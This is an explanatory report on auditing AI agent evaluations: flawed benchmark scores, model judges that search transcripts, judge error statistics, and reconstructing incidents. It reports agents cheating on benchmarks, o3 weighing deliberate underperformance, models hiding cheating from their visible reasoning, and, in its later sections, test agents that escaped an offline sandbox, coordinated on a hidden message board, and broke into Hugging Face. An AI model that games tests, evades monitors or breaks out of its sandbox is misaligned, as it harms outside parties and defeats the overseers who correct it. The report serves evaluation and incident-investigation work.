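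Better benchmarks reduce the number of bad passes, and probably the number of logs an evaluator has to read, but the evaluator still needs some logs to check whether the fixes worked. For a pass that looks clean, *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) adds two checks that reading logs can't replace: whether the benchmark's grader gives the same result again, and whether the agent can repeat the pass.

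### Scores that are too low

Undeserved failures distort a score just as much as the undeserved passes that evaluators have a motive to look for. Kirgis and colleagues report that a scoring bug in HCAST, a benchmark of software tasks, led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that over-strict limits on numerical answers in CORE-Bench led to a 17% underestimate for Claude Opus 4.5.

The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* looked for causes of failure in 1,634 of its transcripts, from three benchmarks. Tool failures again explained little. On SciCode they occurred in 98% of the failed runs and in all of the successful ones. (A run counted as successful here if the agent solved any part of the task.) Barriers in the environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing software package, looked more promising:

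| Benchmark | Failed runs with a barrier | Successful runs with a barrier |
|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 56% | 2% |
| SciCode | 44% | 28% |
| CORE-Bench | 40% | 11% |

The large difference in the AssistantBench row is mostly a result of how the rubric defined a barrier. The judge was supposed to flag one only if the run ended without a final answer, and a run without an answer can hardly succeed. Even on the other two benchmarks, a barrier in a failed run doesn't show that the agent would have succeeded without it. The researchers acknowledge that to test this they would have to restore each run to the moment before the fault, correct the fault and let the agent continue, which they lacked the resources to do.

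A conflict between instructions is easier to interpret. AssistantBench's instructions require a blank answer when an agent can't find the information, but the scaffold's instructions required agents to return an answer and mark it as unsuccessful. Some models wrote a careful explanation of why they could not answer, and the grader scored it as a wrong answer.

### The τ-Bench Airline study

Kirgis and colleagues ran their own test of a score on τ-Bench Airline, the flight-booking part of the customer-service benchmark. A language model plays a customer, and the agent must talk to the customer, look things up in a database, make changes and follow a written policy. The study covers 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all in the same simple scaffold.

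The usual measure, pass^*k*, estimates how often an agent would succeed in all of *k* attempts at a task:

pass^*k* = (1/*T*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> C(*c*<sub>*i*</sub>, *k*) / C(*n*<sub>*i*</sub>, *k*)

Here *T* is the number of tasks, *n*<sub>*i*</sub> is the number of attempts at task *i*, *c*<sub>*i*</sub> is the number that succeeded, and C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The fraction is the share of groups of *k* attempts in which every attempt succeeded. Suppose an agent succeeds in nine of ten attempts at a task and *k* is 5. There are 252 ways to choose five attempts from ten, and 126 of them exclude the failed attempt, so the task contributes 50%. With eight successes it contributes 56/252, or 22%. The measure is harsh, but it suits a job in which every customer expects a correct booking.

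The researchers found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the expected answer conflicted with the airline's written policy, for example by requiring a cancellation that the policy forbids. Eight had ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer. The other eight had faults in the database, the tools or the grading, such as a date of birth in the answer key that differed from the one the agent could look up. When the researchers left out these 25 tasks, the average pass^5 rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. They conclude that the original benchmark understated the agents' performance by about half.

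That conclusion doesn't follow from the rise alone. If the first average covers all 50 tasks, the agents passed the equivalent of 50 × 20.8% = 10.4 tasks. On the 25 that remained, they passed 25 × 40.0% = 10. So they passed the equivalent of only 0.4 of the 25 excluded tasks, or 1.6%. Leaving out half of a test nearly doubles the average whenever agents fail almost all of that half, whether the tasks are broken or just very hard. The case for hidden capability depends entirely on whether the error labels are right.

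This matters because of how the researchers picked tasks for review. They began with tasks on which the agents succeeded less than 5% of the time and on which more capable agents did relatively worse. The second criterion is sensible, since stronger agents should do better on a task that is merely hard. But because the researchers started from the lowest-scoring tasks, any exclusions were bound to raise the average. The rubric also required the model judges to skip every run that the benchmark had marked as a pass, so they could find only tasks that failed a correct agent. Correcting for tasks that passed a wrong one would have lowered the score.

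The labels are fairly reliable. A team at Amazon had reviewed the same 50 tasks, and Kirgis and colleagues learned of this only after finishing their own analysis. The Amazon team flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which were also on the list of 25. The two teams agreed on 41 of the 50 tasks, compared with about 25 expected by chance. The model judges were less selective. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, so the study needed people to make the final decision.

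A cautious auditor could exclude only the 20 tasks that both teams flagged. The agents passed almost none of those, so they would still average between 10 and 10.4 passes on the remaining 30 tasks, or 33% to 35%. The finding would keep its direction and a good part of its size.

Excluding a flawed task is not the same as repairing it, though. Let *q* be the average pass^5 that the agents would get on the 25 flawed tasks after a repair. The score on the whole repaired benchmark would be

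(10 + 25*q*) / 50

The overall score would be 40% if the repaired tasks were as easy as the sound ones (*q* = 40%), but 25% if they were harder (*q* = 10%). Treating 40.0% as the overall score assumes the first case, which only new runs on the repaired tasks could confirm.

### From capability to usefulness

A sound score can still be a poor guide to how an agent will do on real work. Kirgis and colleagues cite research by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, which found that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the SWE-bench solutions that passed the tests. Many of these solutions worked but were hard to read or ignored the project's standards.

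Real customers argue with customer service agents, and 13 of the 25 sound τ-Bench tasks tell the simulated customer to press for something the policy forbids. Kirgis and colleagues used a model judge to find the runs in which the agent gave in and granted an improper refund, credit or upgrade. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5 score, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in.

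An agent that wrongly refuses a valid request and an agent that grants an invalid refund both fail a task, so the score doesn't distinguish them. An airline would want to know which mistake an agent makes, because the first annoys a customer, while the second costs money and teaches customers that arguing works.

The study doesn't show how either model would do with real customers, because it used only thirteen tasks and the customers were language models following a script. Kirgis and colleagues predict that some models with good scores would "degrade catastrophically" against customers who push back, which goes further than their data. The logs support the narrower conclusion that two models with similar scores failed in different ways, and that an airline should test for the expensive kind of failure before choosing between them.

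### From capability to safety

Transcripts from the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* show several expensive failures in the same airline tasks. Gemini 2.0 Flash refunded $200 for a delayed flight when the instructions allowed $100. Claude Opus 4.1 charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer whose budget was $1,000. GPT-5 added a bag to a booking and left out the $50 fee. All the published examples come from the scaffold that leaked test tasks. The leak makes that scaffold's success rate meaningless, but it doesn't explain away these errors, because the extra help should, if anything, have made them rarer.

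These runs failed, so a reader of the score would at least know something had gone wrong. Harm in a successful run is harder to notice. Kirgis and colleagues cite a study of web agents that had to follow a policy document, in which the agents violated the policy in nearly 40% of successful tasks.

In other cases, the evidence is only in the model's reasoning. OpenAI's o3 considered deliberately doing badly on a test of its abilities but then answered honestly, so nothing in its answer showed that it had considered this. An auditor can learn something from finding such a passage, but very little from not finding one. The UK AI Security Institute found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their visible reasoning. When the institute asked them about it afterwards, they described their behavior as wrong in less than half of cases.

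### When only the outcome matters

Another objection is that an agent shows ability when it gets the right result by an unexpected route, and evaluators should not prescribe how it works. Kirgis and colleagues reply that this treats a test as if it were the job. A benchmark exists to predict what an agent will do elsewhere, so it matters whether the agent would still succeed after a small change in the harness or the surroundings.

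The reply works better for some shortcuts than others, depending on whether the shortcut would also exist on the job. A programmer with a new fault can't copy next year's repair from the project's history or look up the answer in a benchmark's dataset, so a pass that relied on either doesn't help predict how the model would do on the job. But GPT-4o did take down the server in CVE-Bench, by a method that also works on some servers outside a test. That run is evidence that the model can knock a server offline, though anyone asking whether it can exploit a specific flaw should discount the run.

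The score also rarely covers every outcome, though the objection assumes it does. A wrong charge to a customer's card is an outcome, and so is a duplicate payment. In the invented kettle example, the shop paid $80 twice and the grader still recorded a pass. Someone who cares only about outcomes therefore has a reason to read the logs, unless the grader checks everything the agent changed.

How an evaluator counts shortcuts can matter more than anything else in the result. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of human work, that the model completes half of the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) calculated it in three ways:

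| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. The second estimate has a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because leaving out those runs removed all the data for several of the longest tasks. Counting them as failures could underestimate the model, since it might have been able to do the tasks without the shortcuts. METR could see from the logs that the measurement had failed, but to get the missing result it would have to close the shortcuts and run the tasks again.

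## Searching thousands of logs with model judges

Evaluators can't read 10,000 transcripts by hand, so they use a model judge, a language model that labels each log according to a written rubric. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes using judges to look for cheating because the centre had too many transcripts to review by hand. When cheating is rare, a judge that wrongly flags 2% of runs without cheating can produce more false cases than real ones. An auditor needs to know how the rubric defines a case and how often the judge mislabels a log before trusting its counts.

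### From a question to a set of labels

Dubois and colleagues divide the work into seven steps, and UK AISI, where many of them work, recommends the same order:

1. Decide what the analysis is for.
2. Assemble the logs in one database.
3. Read a sample.
4. Restate the question in terms of signs that a reader could point to in a log.
5. Write the automated check, with a rubric if a model will apply it.
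6. Compare its labels with labels from people.
7. Analyse the results.

In their running example, the researchers wanted to know whether models' lower-than-expected scores on hacking challenges were valid. They gathered 1,247 transcripts from four models and left out incomplete runs. That is reasonable for checking scores, but an auditor looking for harm should keep the incomplete runs, because an agent can delete a database and then crash.

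For the reading step, Dubois and colleagues suggest picking runs that are likely to be odd, such as passes with suspiciously few steps or runs that ended close to a limit. In their sample, some agents called key steps "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. A search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few more of these runs but missed refusals that were worded differently. (Word searches work better on error messages with fixed wording, such as "command not found".) So the researchers wrote a rubric with four labels: no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal (the agent avoids the task without saying so) and critical refusal (the agent never attempts the task).

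They started with ten transcripts and then moved to twenty. The judge sometimes continued the hacking challenge instead of grading the attempt, so they clarified the prompt. They recommend asking a judge to explain its label before giving it and to cite the relevant messages, since judges sometimes report things not in the log.

One researcher then labelled 400 transcripts by hand. Against these labels, the judge had an F1 score of 0.998 out of 1 for detecting whether the agent refused. F1 combines precision, the share of flags that are right, with sensitivity (also called recall), the share of real cases that the judge flags. A review of the results still found models that had abandoned tasks by claiming the tasks were unsolvable, and the researchers widened the definition of indirect refusal to cover them. A high score means that the judge agrees with the person who made the labels, but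 that person may have defined the category too narrowly or too broadly.

The researchers tested the new definition on the same validation set. Kirgis and colleagues advise validating on runs that were not used to refine the rubric whenever possible, because a rubric adjusted to fit one set of runs tends to look better on that set than on others. Switching judge models also requires validating again, since two models can apply the same rubric differently.

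### Narrowing "did it cheat?"

Transluce points out that behaviours such as cheating are easy to recognise but hard to describe precisely, and that model judges apply a rubric literally. Kirgis and colleagues compare drafting a rubric to a funnel. The evaluator starts with a general question, reads examples where the answer is unclear, and adds conditions until they settle each case.

Suppose, in an invented example, that agents have to repair a fault in a software project whose git history contains the later, official fix. The auditor's drafts might go like this:

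| Draft | A run on which two readers would disagree |
|---|---|
| Did the agent cheat? | The agent copied the fix from the history, and nothing in its instructions forbade this |
| Did it go outside the task's scope or rules to reach the goal by a shortcut? | The agent browsed the history to learn the project's style and saw the title of the fix |
| Did it view code written after the task's starting version? | The agent viewed newer code in an unrelated file |

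The middle draft is close to the definition that UK AISI uses for its cybersecurity tests. It works better there because each of those tasks has a defined scope and a set of rules. For the coding tasks, the auditor might end up with three questions in a fixed order:

1. Before the agent's last edit, did a tool result show it any lines of the official fix? Titles and descriptions of changes do not count. If not, label the run "no exposure" and stop.
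2. Does the submission contain those lines, allowing for changed names and layout? If not, label the run "exposed, not used" and stop.
3. Did the agent's instructions forbid reading later versions? Label the run "used, forbidden" or "used, not forbidden", and quote the rule if there is one.

The judge has to cite a message number for each answer. It also needs the official fix, the full instructions and the tool results. If any of these is missing, its answer is only a guess.

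The final version of the rubric doesn't contain the word "cheat". An auditor assessing capability would discount every pass in which the agent used the fix, while one assessing conduct would care mainly about the runs where a rule forbade it. However, if the official fix is one line long, an agent that saw it might have written the same line anyway, and the label would still be "used". Two readers would agree on that label but still not know whether the agent needed the help.

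CAISI's rubrics are similar in form. Each one lists the known tricks for a benchmark, with examples of what to include and exclude, and has an "other" category for tricks nobody anticipated. Three judge models score every transcript and give a confidence from 1 to 10. CAISI's published counts start from cases with an average of at least 5.

Before any judge uses the rubric, two people should label the same runs separately. Their raw agreement can be misleading when cases are rare. Suppose each reader flags 5 of 100 runs, but only two runs are on both lists. They agree on 94 runs, which sounds excellent. But if each had picked five runs at random, they would still agree on about 90.5% of them (0.05<sup>2</sup> + 0.95<sup>2</sup>). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

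κ = (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.37

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. A kappa of 0.37 is low enough that the readers should discuss the six runs they disagreed on and rewrite the rubric.

### Docent and Inspect Scout

Two tools, Inspect Scout and Docent, now handle most of the mechanical work. Meridian Labs developed Inspect Scout with UK AISI, and Transluce developed Docent.

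A Scout user writes a scanner, a short program that either matches a pattern or asks a judge model a question, and runs it on every transcript. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout*, the tool can import logs from Inspect and several other platforms. If the user supplies human labels, Scout compares the judge's answers with them and calculates the judge's accuracy, precision and recall.

With Docent, the user asks a coding agent a question in plain words, and the agent writes a program to answer it. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* describes how the program alternates between database queries and "reading steps", in which a judge model reads what the query selected. For example, one query might select 100 transcripts of another agent's work. A judge then summarises that agent's mistakes in each transcript, another query collects the summaries, and a second judge sorts them into five to ten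 groups.

| | Inspect Scout | Docent |
|---|---|---|
| Best suited to | Applying a fixed test to many logs and measuring its accuracy | Finding and grouping patterns that nobody has named yet |
| Who writes the check | The user | A coding agent, from the user's question |
| What the judge reads by default | All messages except system messages | All messages, but no metadata such as scores |
| Labels from people | Compares them with the judge's answers during a scan | Stores them beside the runs, for measuring the judge |

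The tools overlap, and an auditor could use Docent to discover a behaviour and Scout to count it. Transluce warns that a model asked to compare two logs will probably produce a difference even if there isn't a valid one. It recommends asking the model to measure something in each log, such as how long the agent explored files before editing them, and comparing the measurements yourself. Transluce also no longer recommends its separate rubric-refinement tool as the main method, because the coding agent now drafts the judge's prompts. An auditor has to read those prompts as closely as a rubric written by hand.

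Scout's defaults can make the judge misapply the rubric for the coding tasks. Meridian Labs' *LLM Scanner* states that the standard scanner removes system messages before the judge reads a transcript. If the rule against reading later versions is in the system message, the judge will not see it and will label every violation "used, not forbidden". The user can turn off the removal of system messages.

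Judges can also refuse to read a transcript. Scout records refusals as errors, and Meridian Labs' *Workflow* explains that a user can choose to ignore them and mark the scan complete. The auditor should count refused transcripts as unread, not as clean. They may well be the most interesting, since a judge is more likely to refuse a transcript full of hacking or biology.

### How many flags are real

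Suppose the judge reads 10,000 runs and flags 3% of them, or 300. From earlier tests, the auditor knows that it has a sensitivity of 90%, so it flags nine real cases in ten, and a specificity of 98%, so it correctly passes over 98 innocent runs in 100. The flagged runs are a mixture of real cases and false alarms. If *P* is the true share of cases, *F* the flagged share, *Se* the sensitivity and *Sp* the specificity, then

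*F* = *P* × *Se* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *Sp*)

Solving for *P* gives

*P* = (*F* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1) = (0.03 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.01 / 0.88 ≈ 1.1%

The behaviour is therefore only about a third as common as the flags suggest. In whole runs, after rounding:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real case | 102 | 12 | 114 |
| Innocent run | 198 | 9,688 | 9,886 |
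| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

The judge rarely flags an innocent run, but about two in three of its flags are false because there are nearly 90 innocent runs for every real case.

The corrected figure depends on accurate error rates, and for rare behaviour the specificity matters most. If the specificity were 97% instead of 98%, false alarms alone would account for all 300 flags and the estimate would be zero. At 99%, the estimate would be 2.2%. Suppose the auditor measured the specificity on 200 runs without the behaviour and the judge wrongly flagged four of them. The 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate would run from about 0.5% to 5%, so the true share of cases could be anywhere from zero to 2.8%. A couple of hundred runs is clearly too few for rare behaviour, though Dubois and colleagues list the right size for a validation set as an open question.

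If people have time to read all 300 flagged runs, they can get a better estimate. They would confirm about 102 cases, and dividing by the sensitivity gives 102 / 0.90 ≈ 113, which is close to the true number. This method doesn't require knowing the specificity.

The judge's sensitivity is harder to measure. If an auditor checks 100 flagged and 100 unflagged runs, the unflagged sample will probably contain no real cases, because there are only 12 among the 9,700 unflagged runs. The judge will then appear to miss nothing. Testing the judge on cases that people have already found, as UK AISI did with its cheating monitor, avoids this problem, but those cases may be biased toward the obvious ones.

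Precision measured on a validation set of known cases is misleading when real cases are more common in the set than in the logs. If half the set consists of real cases, 98% of this judge's flags will be correct, compared with 34% in the 10,000 runs. Scout's headline accuracy figure, the average of sensitivity and specificity, would be 94% for this judge. It would also be 94% for a judge with 98% sensitivity and 90% specificity, but only about one in ten of that judge's flags in the 10,000 runs would be correct.

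Comparing two models also requires assuming that the judge makes errors at the same rate for both. Suppose 1% of each model's runs are real cases, but the judge has a specificity of 98% for model A and 97% for model B, perhaps because B's writing is more confusing. The judge will flag 2.9% of A's runs and 3.9% of B's, so B will look a third worse. Dubois and colleagues note that judges can also favour output from models similar to themselves, so the auditor should validate the judge on each model separately.

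### Searching for rare harm and estimating frequency

A search for rare harm should favour catching cases, since people can quickly dismiss a false alarm. Suppose 20 of the 10,000 runs contain serious harm, and the auditor can set the judge to be loose or strict:

| | Loose judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 95% | 60% |
| Specificity | 95% | 99.9% |
| Real cases found | 19 | 12 |
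| False alarms | 499 | 10 |
| Runs for people to read | 518 | 22 |

For a search, the loose judge is much better. It requires 496 more readings but finds seven more harmful runs. Lowering the confidence required for a flag makes a judge looser, as does flagging a run when any one of several judges flags it.

The loose judge's raw count is useless for estimating frequency, since it gives a rate of 5.2% when the true rate is 0.2%. The strict judge's count of 22 is nearly right, but only because its ten false alarms happen to offset its eight misses. If the number of harmful runs doubled to 40, it would flag 34. An estimate therefore needs the judge's false-alarm and miss rates, even when the raw count looks sensible.

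UK AISI describes its published cheating rates as lower bounds because its judge may have missed some cases. The rates are lower bounds only if the judge raised fewer false alarms than it missed cases. UK AISI revised the judge several times to reduce false alarms. CAISI's method is safer because people confirmed every successful case in its counts.

### When the judge finds nothing

Finding no cases in *n* runs doesn't mean that the rate is zero. If a behaviour occurs in a share *p* of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% and solving gives

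*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

If a behaviour appears in none of 10,000 runs, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that it occurs in fewer than 3 runs in 10,000. If it appears in none of 100 runs, the rate could still be as high as 3%.

This bound assumes the judge catches every case. With a sensitivity of *Se*, it becomes 3 / (*n* × *Se*). If the judge catches half of all cases, the bound doubles to 6 in 10,000. If the judge can't detect the behaviour at all, perhaps because the harness never recorded the relevant events, the sensitivity is zero and there is no bound, however many runs the judge reads. An auditor who reports that a search found nothing should also report how many planted or known cases the same judge caught.

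The runs must also resemble the ones the claim is about. Finding no misbehavior in ten thousand test runs does not establish an upper limit on how often an agent misbehaves with real customers.

### Does the behaviour affect success?

Once the logs have labels, an auditor can check whether a behaviour is associated with success. Kirgis and colleagues recommend first comparing how often it occurs in passed and failed runs. If nearly all the shortcuts are in failed runs, they have hardly inflated the score. If a rubric for mistakes flags more passes than failures, the rubric may be faulty.

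The next step is the risk ratio, which is the success rate of runs with the behaviour divided by the success rate of runs without it. Suppose an auditor labels 1,000 runs by whether the agent wrote its own tests:

| | Wrote tests | Did not write tests | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 320 of 400 passed (80%) | 80 of 100 passed (80%) | 1.0 |
| Hard tasks | 20 of 100 passed (20%) | 80 of 400 passed (20%) | 1.0 |
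| All tasks | 340 of 500 passed (68%) | 160 of 500 passed (32%) | 2.1 |

Agents that wrote tests were twice as likely to succeed overall, but writing tests made no difference among tasks of equal difficulty. The agents wrote more tests on easy tasks, where they would have passed anyway.

Kirgis and colleagues recommend using a statistical model to adjust for the task, the AI model and the benchmark, which is possible with enough data. The adjustment can't account for anything that wasn't recorded. Progress may also lead to tests, rather than tests to progress, if an agent writes them only once its solution is nearly finished. Showing that tests help would take an experiment, such as having the harness require them in a random half of the runs.

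False flags usually pull the ratio towards 1. If 90% of runs with a real shortcut pass and 50% of the others do, the true ratio is 1.8. Because two-thirds of the first judge's flags are false, it would give a ratio of about 1.3. Showing a judge the result of a run may also affect what it flags. CAISI gives its judges each run's original score, which helps them find undeserved passes. But a judge looking for mistakes might report more of them if it is told that the run failed.

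### Unreliable judges and expensive logs

Some evaluators object that model judges bring back the problem they are supposed to solve. If we don't trust a language model to do a long task properly, it is unclear why we should trust one to grade the work. And if the judge needs checking, whatever checks the judge might need checking too.

Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one specific behaviour in a fixed text is far easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps. This argument is convincing for behaviour that occurs at one point in a log, such as opening a forbidden file. But models tend to overlook things in the middle of long texts, so it is less convincing for questions about the whole run, such as whether the agent gradually gave up. Dubois and colleagues say it is still unclear how quickly judges get worse as logs get longer.

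People ultimately have to check the judges, and people also make mistakes. Two human teams reviewing the same 50 τ-Bench tasks disagreed on nine of them. An auditor can still use an imperfect judge if validation has measured its error rates, because those rates can support an estimate, as the arithmetic above shows. An outcome score can't be corrected when the share of copied answers is unknown. A company that reports a judge's findings without its error rates has therefore not answered the objection.

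Adding more judges offers limited protection against errors because judges tend to make the same mistakes. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both flagged 29 of the τ-Bench tasks, but the researchers labeled at least six of those as sound. If a judge can mistake a hacking challenge for its own instructions, an agent could presumably also influence the judge by planting instructions in the log.

The other objection is that the money spent on judges could pay for more test runs. Kirgis and colleagues answer that a judge reads a log only a few times, whereas the agent's model rereads the conversation at every step. If each of 100 steps adds 1,000 tokens, the agent's model processes about 5 million input tokens, while one reading of the finished log takes a judge 100,000, or about 2% of that. The saving in money is smaller because providers charge less for cached text.

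At a hypothetical price of $2 per million tokens, one pass through 10,000 such logs would cost $2,000. Meridian Labs says that batch processing, which can take up to a day, typically halves the price. At half price, three judges would cost $3,000 in total. With million-token logs they would cost $30,000, which is an obstacle for a small auditor. For the shorter logs, paying people to review flagged runs may cost more than the judges. At 20 minutes each, reading 300 flagged runs takes 100 hours.

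An auditor can save money by giving the judge only part of each log. Docent can select the last five messages, or the messages on either side of an error. The last five messages are fine for finding out how a run ended, but they won't include a password theft at step 12 of 100.

More test runs reduce the random error in a score, but they don't correct for copied answers. If one pass in ten comes from a copied answer, that share will stay the same after ten times as many runs.

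### When the log contains less reasoning

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving AI system are weakening. Monitors typically read both an agent's actions and its written reasoning. A judge that sees only the actions can establish what an agent did, but often not why. For example, an agent may run the same command to open a project's git history whether it is learning the project's style or looking for the fix.

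Missing reasoning already affects the search for cheating. UK AISI found that Claude Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning for the action that counted as cheating, because the model controls when it writes reasoning. The institute left GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of that part of the analysis because it didn't have access to their full reasoning.

Rubrics that depend on actions and their effects will be least affected. A judge can answer the three questions about the git history without the agent's reasoning, since they cover what the agent saw, what it submitted and what its instructions allowed. A rubric about whether the agent meant to deceive anyone needs an "undetermined" label, or the judge will have to guess.

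Error rates measured on logs with reasoning don't carry over to logs without it. An auditor can measure the difference by running the same judge twice on the same labelled runs, once with the reasoning and once using Scout's option to hide it. If the judge's sensitivity falls from 90% to 45% without the reasoning, it will find half as many cases in a new model whose logs omit it, even if that model misbehaves as often as the old one. Anyone comparing the raw counts would then wrongly conclude that the new model is better behaved.

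## Reconstructing an incident from logs

Searching thousands of logs shows how often something happens. After a serious incident, people also want to know what happened in that one case, in what order and why. An investigator usually has to work this out from records that nobody designed for the purpose:

1. Preserve the records. Copy the transcripts, telemetry and outside logs before anyone repairs or resets a system, and keep the model, the prompts and the exact version of the harness.
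2. Build a timeline. Put the events from every record on one clock and mark which times are estimates.
3. Link each act to what the agent had been told and had seen by then.
4. Compare the account with second records, especially those of whoever suffered the harm.
5. List the rival explanations and look for evidence that would separate them.
6. Replay the scenario where possible, changing one thing at a time.

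Investigators rarely complete the steps in order, because comparing one record with a second often reveals a gap, so they have to go back for more data.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model it did not plan to release, on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can attack a program through a specified flaw. The agents were supposed to work alone and offline, but many left each other messages on an internal server that supplied software packages, reached the internet through that server and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

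The report's dated events show how much OpenAI's staff knew at each stage:

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What people noticed |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | Posted a first message on the package server during training | Nothing |
| May 26 | Reached the internet through the server | Around this time, an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| June 26–27 | Gained administrator rights on the server | An alert led responders to the message board; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
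| July 4–7 | Overloaded the server until it failed | Responders found the compromise and rebuilt the server; tests resumed |
| July 8 | Reached the internet again and started a new board | Nothing |
| July 11 | Took the first data from Hugging Face's production systems | Nothing at OpenAI |
| July 13 | Lost access | Hugging Face had shut them out |
| July 19 | Moved through OpenAI's own systems | An alert led OpenAI to stop the tests |
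| July 20 | | OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in |

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in publicly on July 16. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

A second record established who the intruder was, but the match required evidence from both companies. On July 20, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files they had preserved from an outside storage account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. While investigating, Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the name of OpenAI's package server.

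### Who investigated, and what they saw

OpenAI investigated with help from outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike. Hugging Face published its own 23-page report on July 29, to which OpenAI contributed (Fortune, 2026), so the two companies' written accounts are less independent of each other than their logs are.

The outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's report. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. They analysed a copy of the message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' raw reasoning. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

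OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13, which excluded the training runs in May and the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. The agreed questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether OpenAI's safeguards and response were adequate. The investigators could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report, and it allowed only thirty direct quotations from the models' reasoning.

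METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 of free model access. It says that any OpenAI redaction important to its conclusions is noted in the text. It stands by those conclusions, but acknowledges that a wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders affected some judgment calls in drafting and redaction. This may have affected the report's tone.

The three investigators could not read the transcripts themselves because many ran to millions of tokens. If the average were two million, the set would hold 2.6 billion tokens, and one person reading 400 tokens a minute would need about 54 working years. So the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, do most of the reading, and they spot-checked what it found. The model once missed a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent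 it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious code change under a harmless-looking description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR did not notice the model lying but is not confident that it would have noticed if it had.

### Finding out what was missing

The first transcripts OpenAI supplied, about 285, came from searches for signs of the intrusion. To check their coverage, METR drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and METR found the transcripts for only three of them. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 such messages and estimated that the set contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity, so an account based on those transcripts alone could have missed most of the attack.

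For the third visit, OpenAI added 1,196 transcripts, some of which METR already had. They came from a simple search for ExploitGym runs that had interacted with the main board. METR repeated its test on 100 new messages:

| Result | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the action that wrote the message | 93 |
| Found the agent but not the action | 6 |
| Found neither | 1 |

METR concludes that the agents in its set produced well over 95% of the board's activity, and that a bit over 90% of the activity appears in the transcripts. The sample supports this fairly well, although METR found 99 of 100 writers, which puts the lower bound of the 95% confidence interval for the first figure at about 95%. The test also cannot detect an agent that joined the attack without using the board, because OpenAI selected the transcripts by their use of the board and METR drew its test messages from it.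 METR did find agents exchanging files elsewhere, but judged this a small minority of their communication.

Some evidence was missing when the investigators arrived. On July 6, OpenAI switched to a rebuilt server that had none of the old board's messages, and METR saw only one transcript from before that date. OpenAI reports that it preserved the old server's storage, so more of this evidence may exist. The copy of the new board dates from July 20, after agents had held administrator rights on the server. METR saw agents try and fail to delete messages, but it could not rule out that they later succeeded, because it had no earlier copy for comparison.

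### Rebuilding the clock

The transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of each run but no times for individual actions. OpenAI told METR that it could not recover those within the time and computing power available. METR therefore looked for moments when an agent happened to see the real time, for example in a reply from a web server, and estimated the times in between. If an agent saw the clock at *t*<sub>0</sub> and again at *t*<sub>1</sub>, with *n* steps between them, the estimate for step *i* is

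*t*<sub>0</sub> + (*i*/*n*)(*t*<sub>1</sub> − *t*<sub>0</sub>)

Suppose an agent sees a timestamp of 10:00 and then, 40 steps later, one of 10:20. The formula puts the end of step 10 at 10:05, but it assumes every step takes equally long. If step 3 was a command that ran for 12 minutes and the other 39 steps split the remaining eight minutes equally, step 10 ended just before 10:14.

METR tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times one by one and estimating each from its neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off. Known times tend to cluster, so the test is weak evidence of accuracy in the sparse stretches where errors are most likely. OpenAI also supplied exact times for 20 actions, and the estimates were accurate to within a few minutes.

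Errors of that size can change an account of which agent learned from which, though not of which day the attack began. METR found three agents that seemed to have altered their own tool results earlier than the agent whose technique later spread. Either those three discovered the technique independently or the estimated times are wrong.

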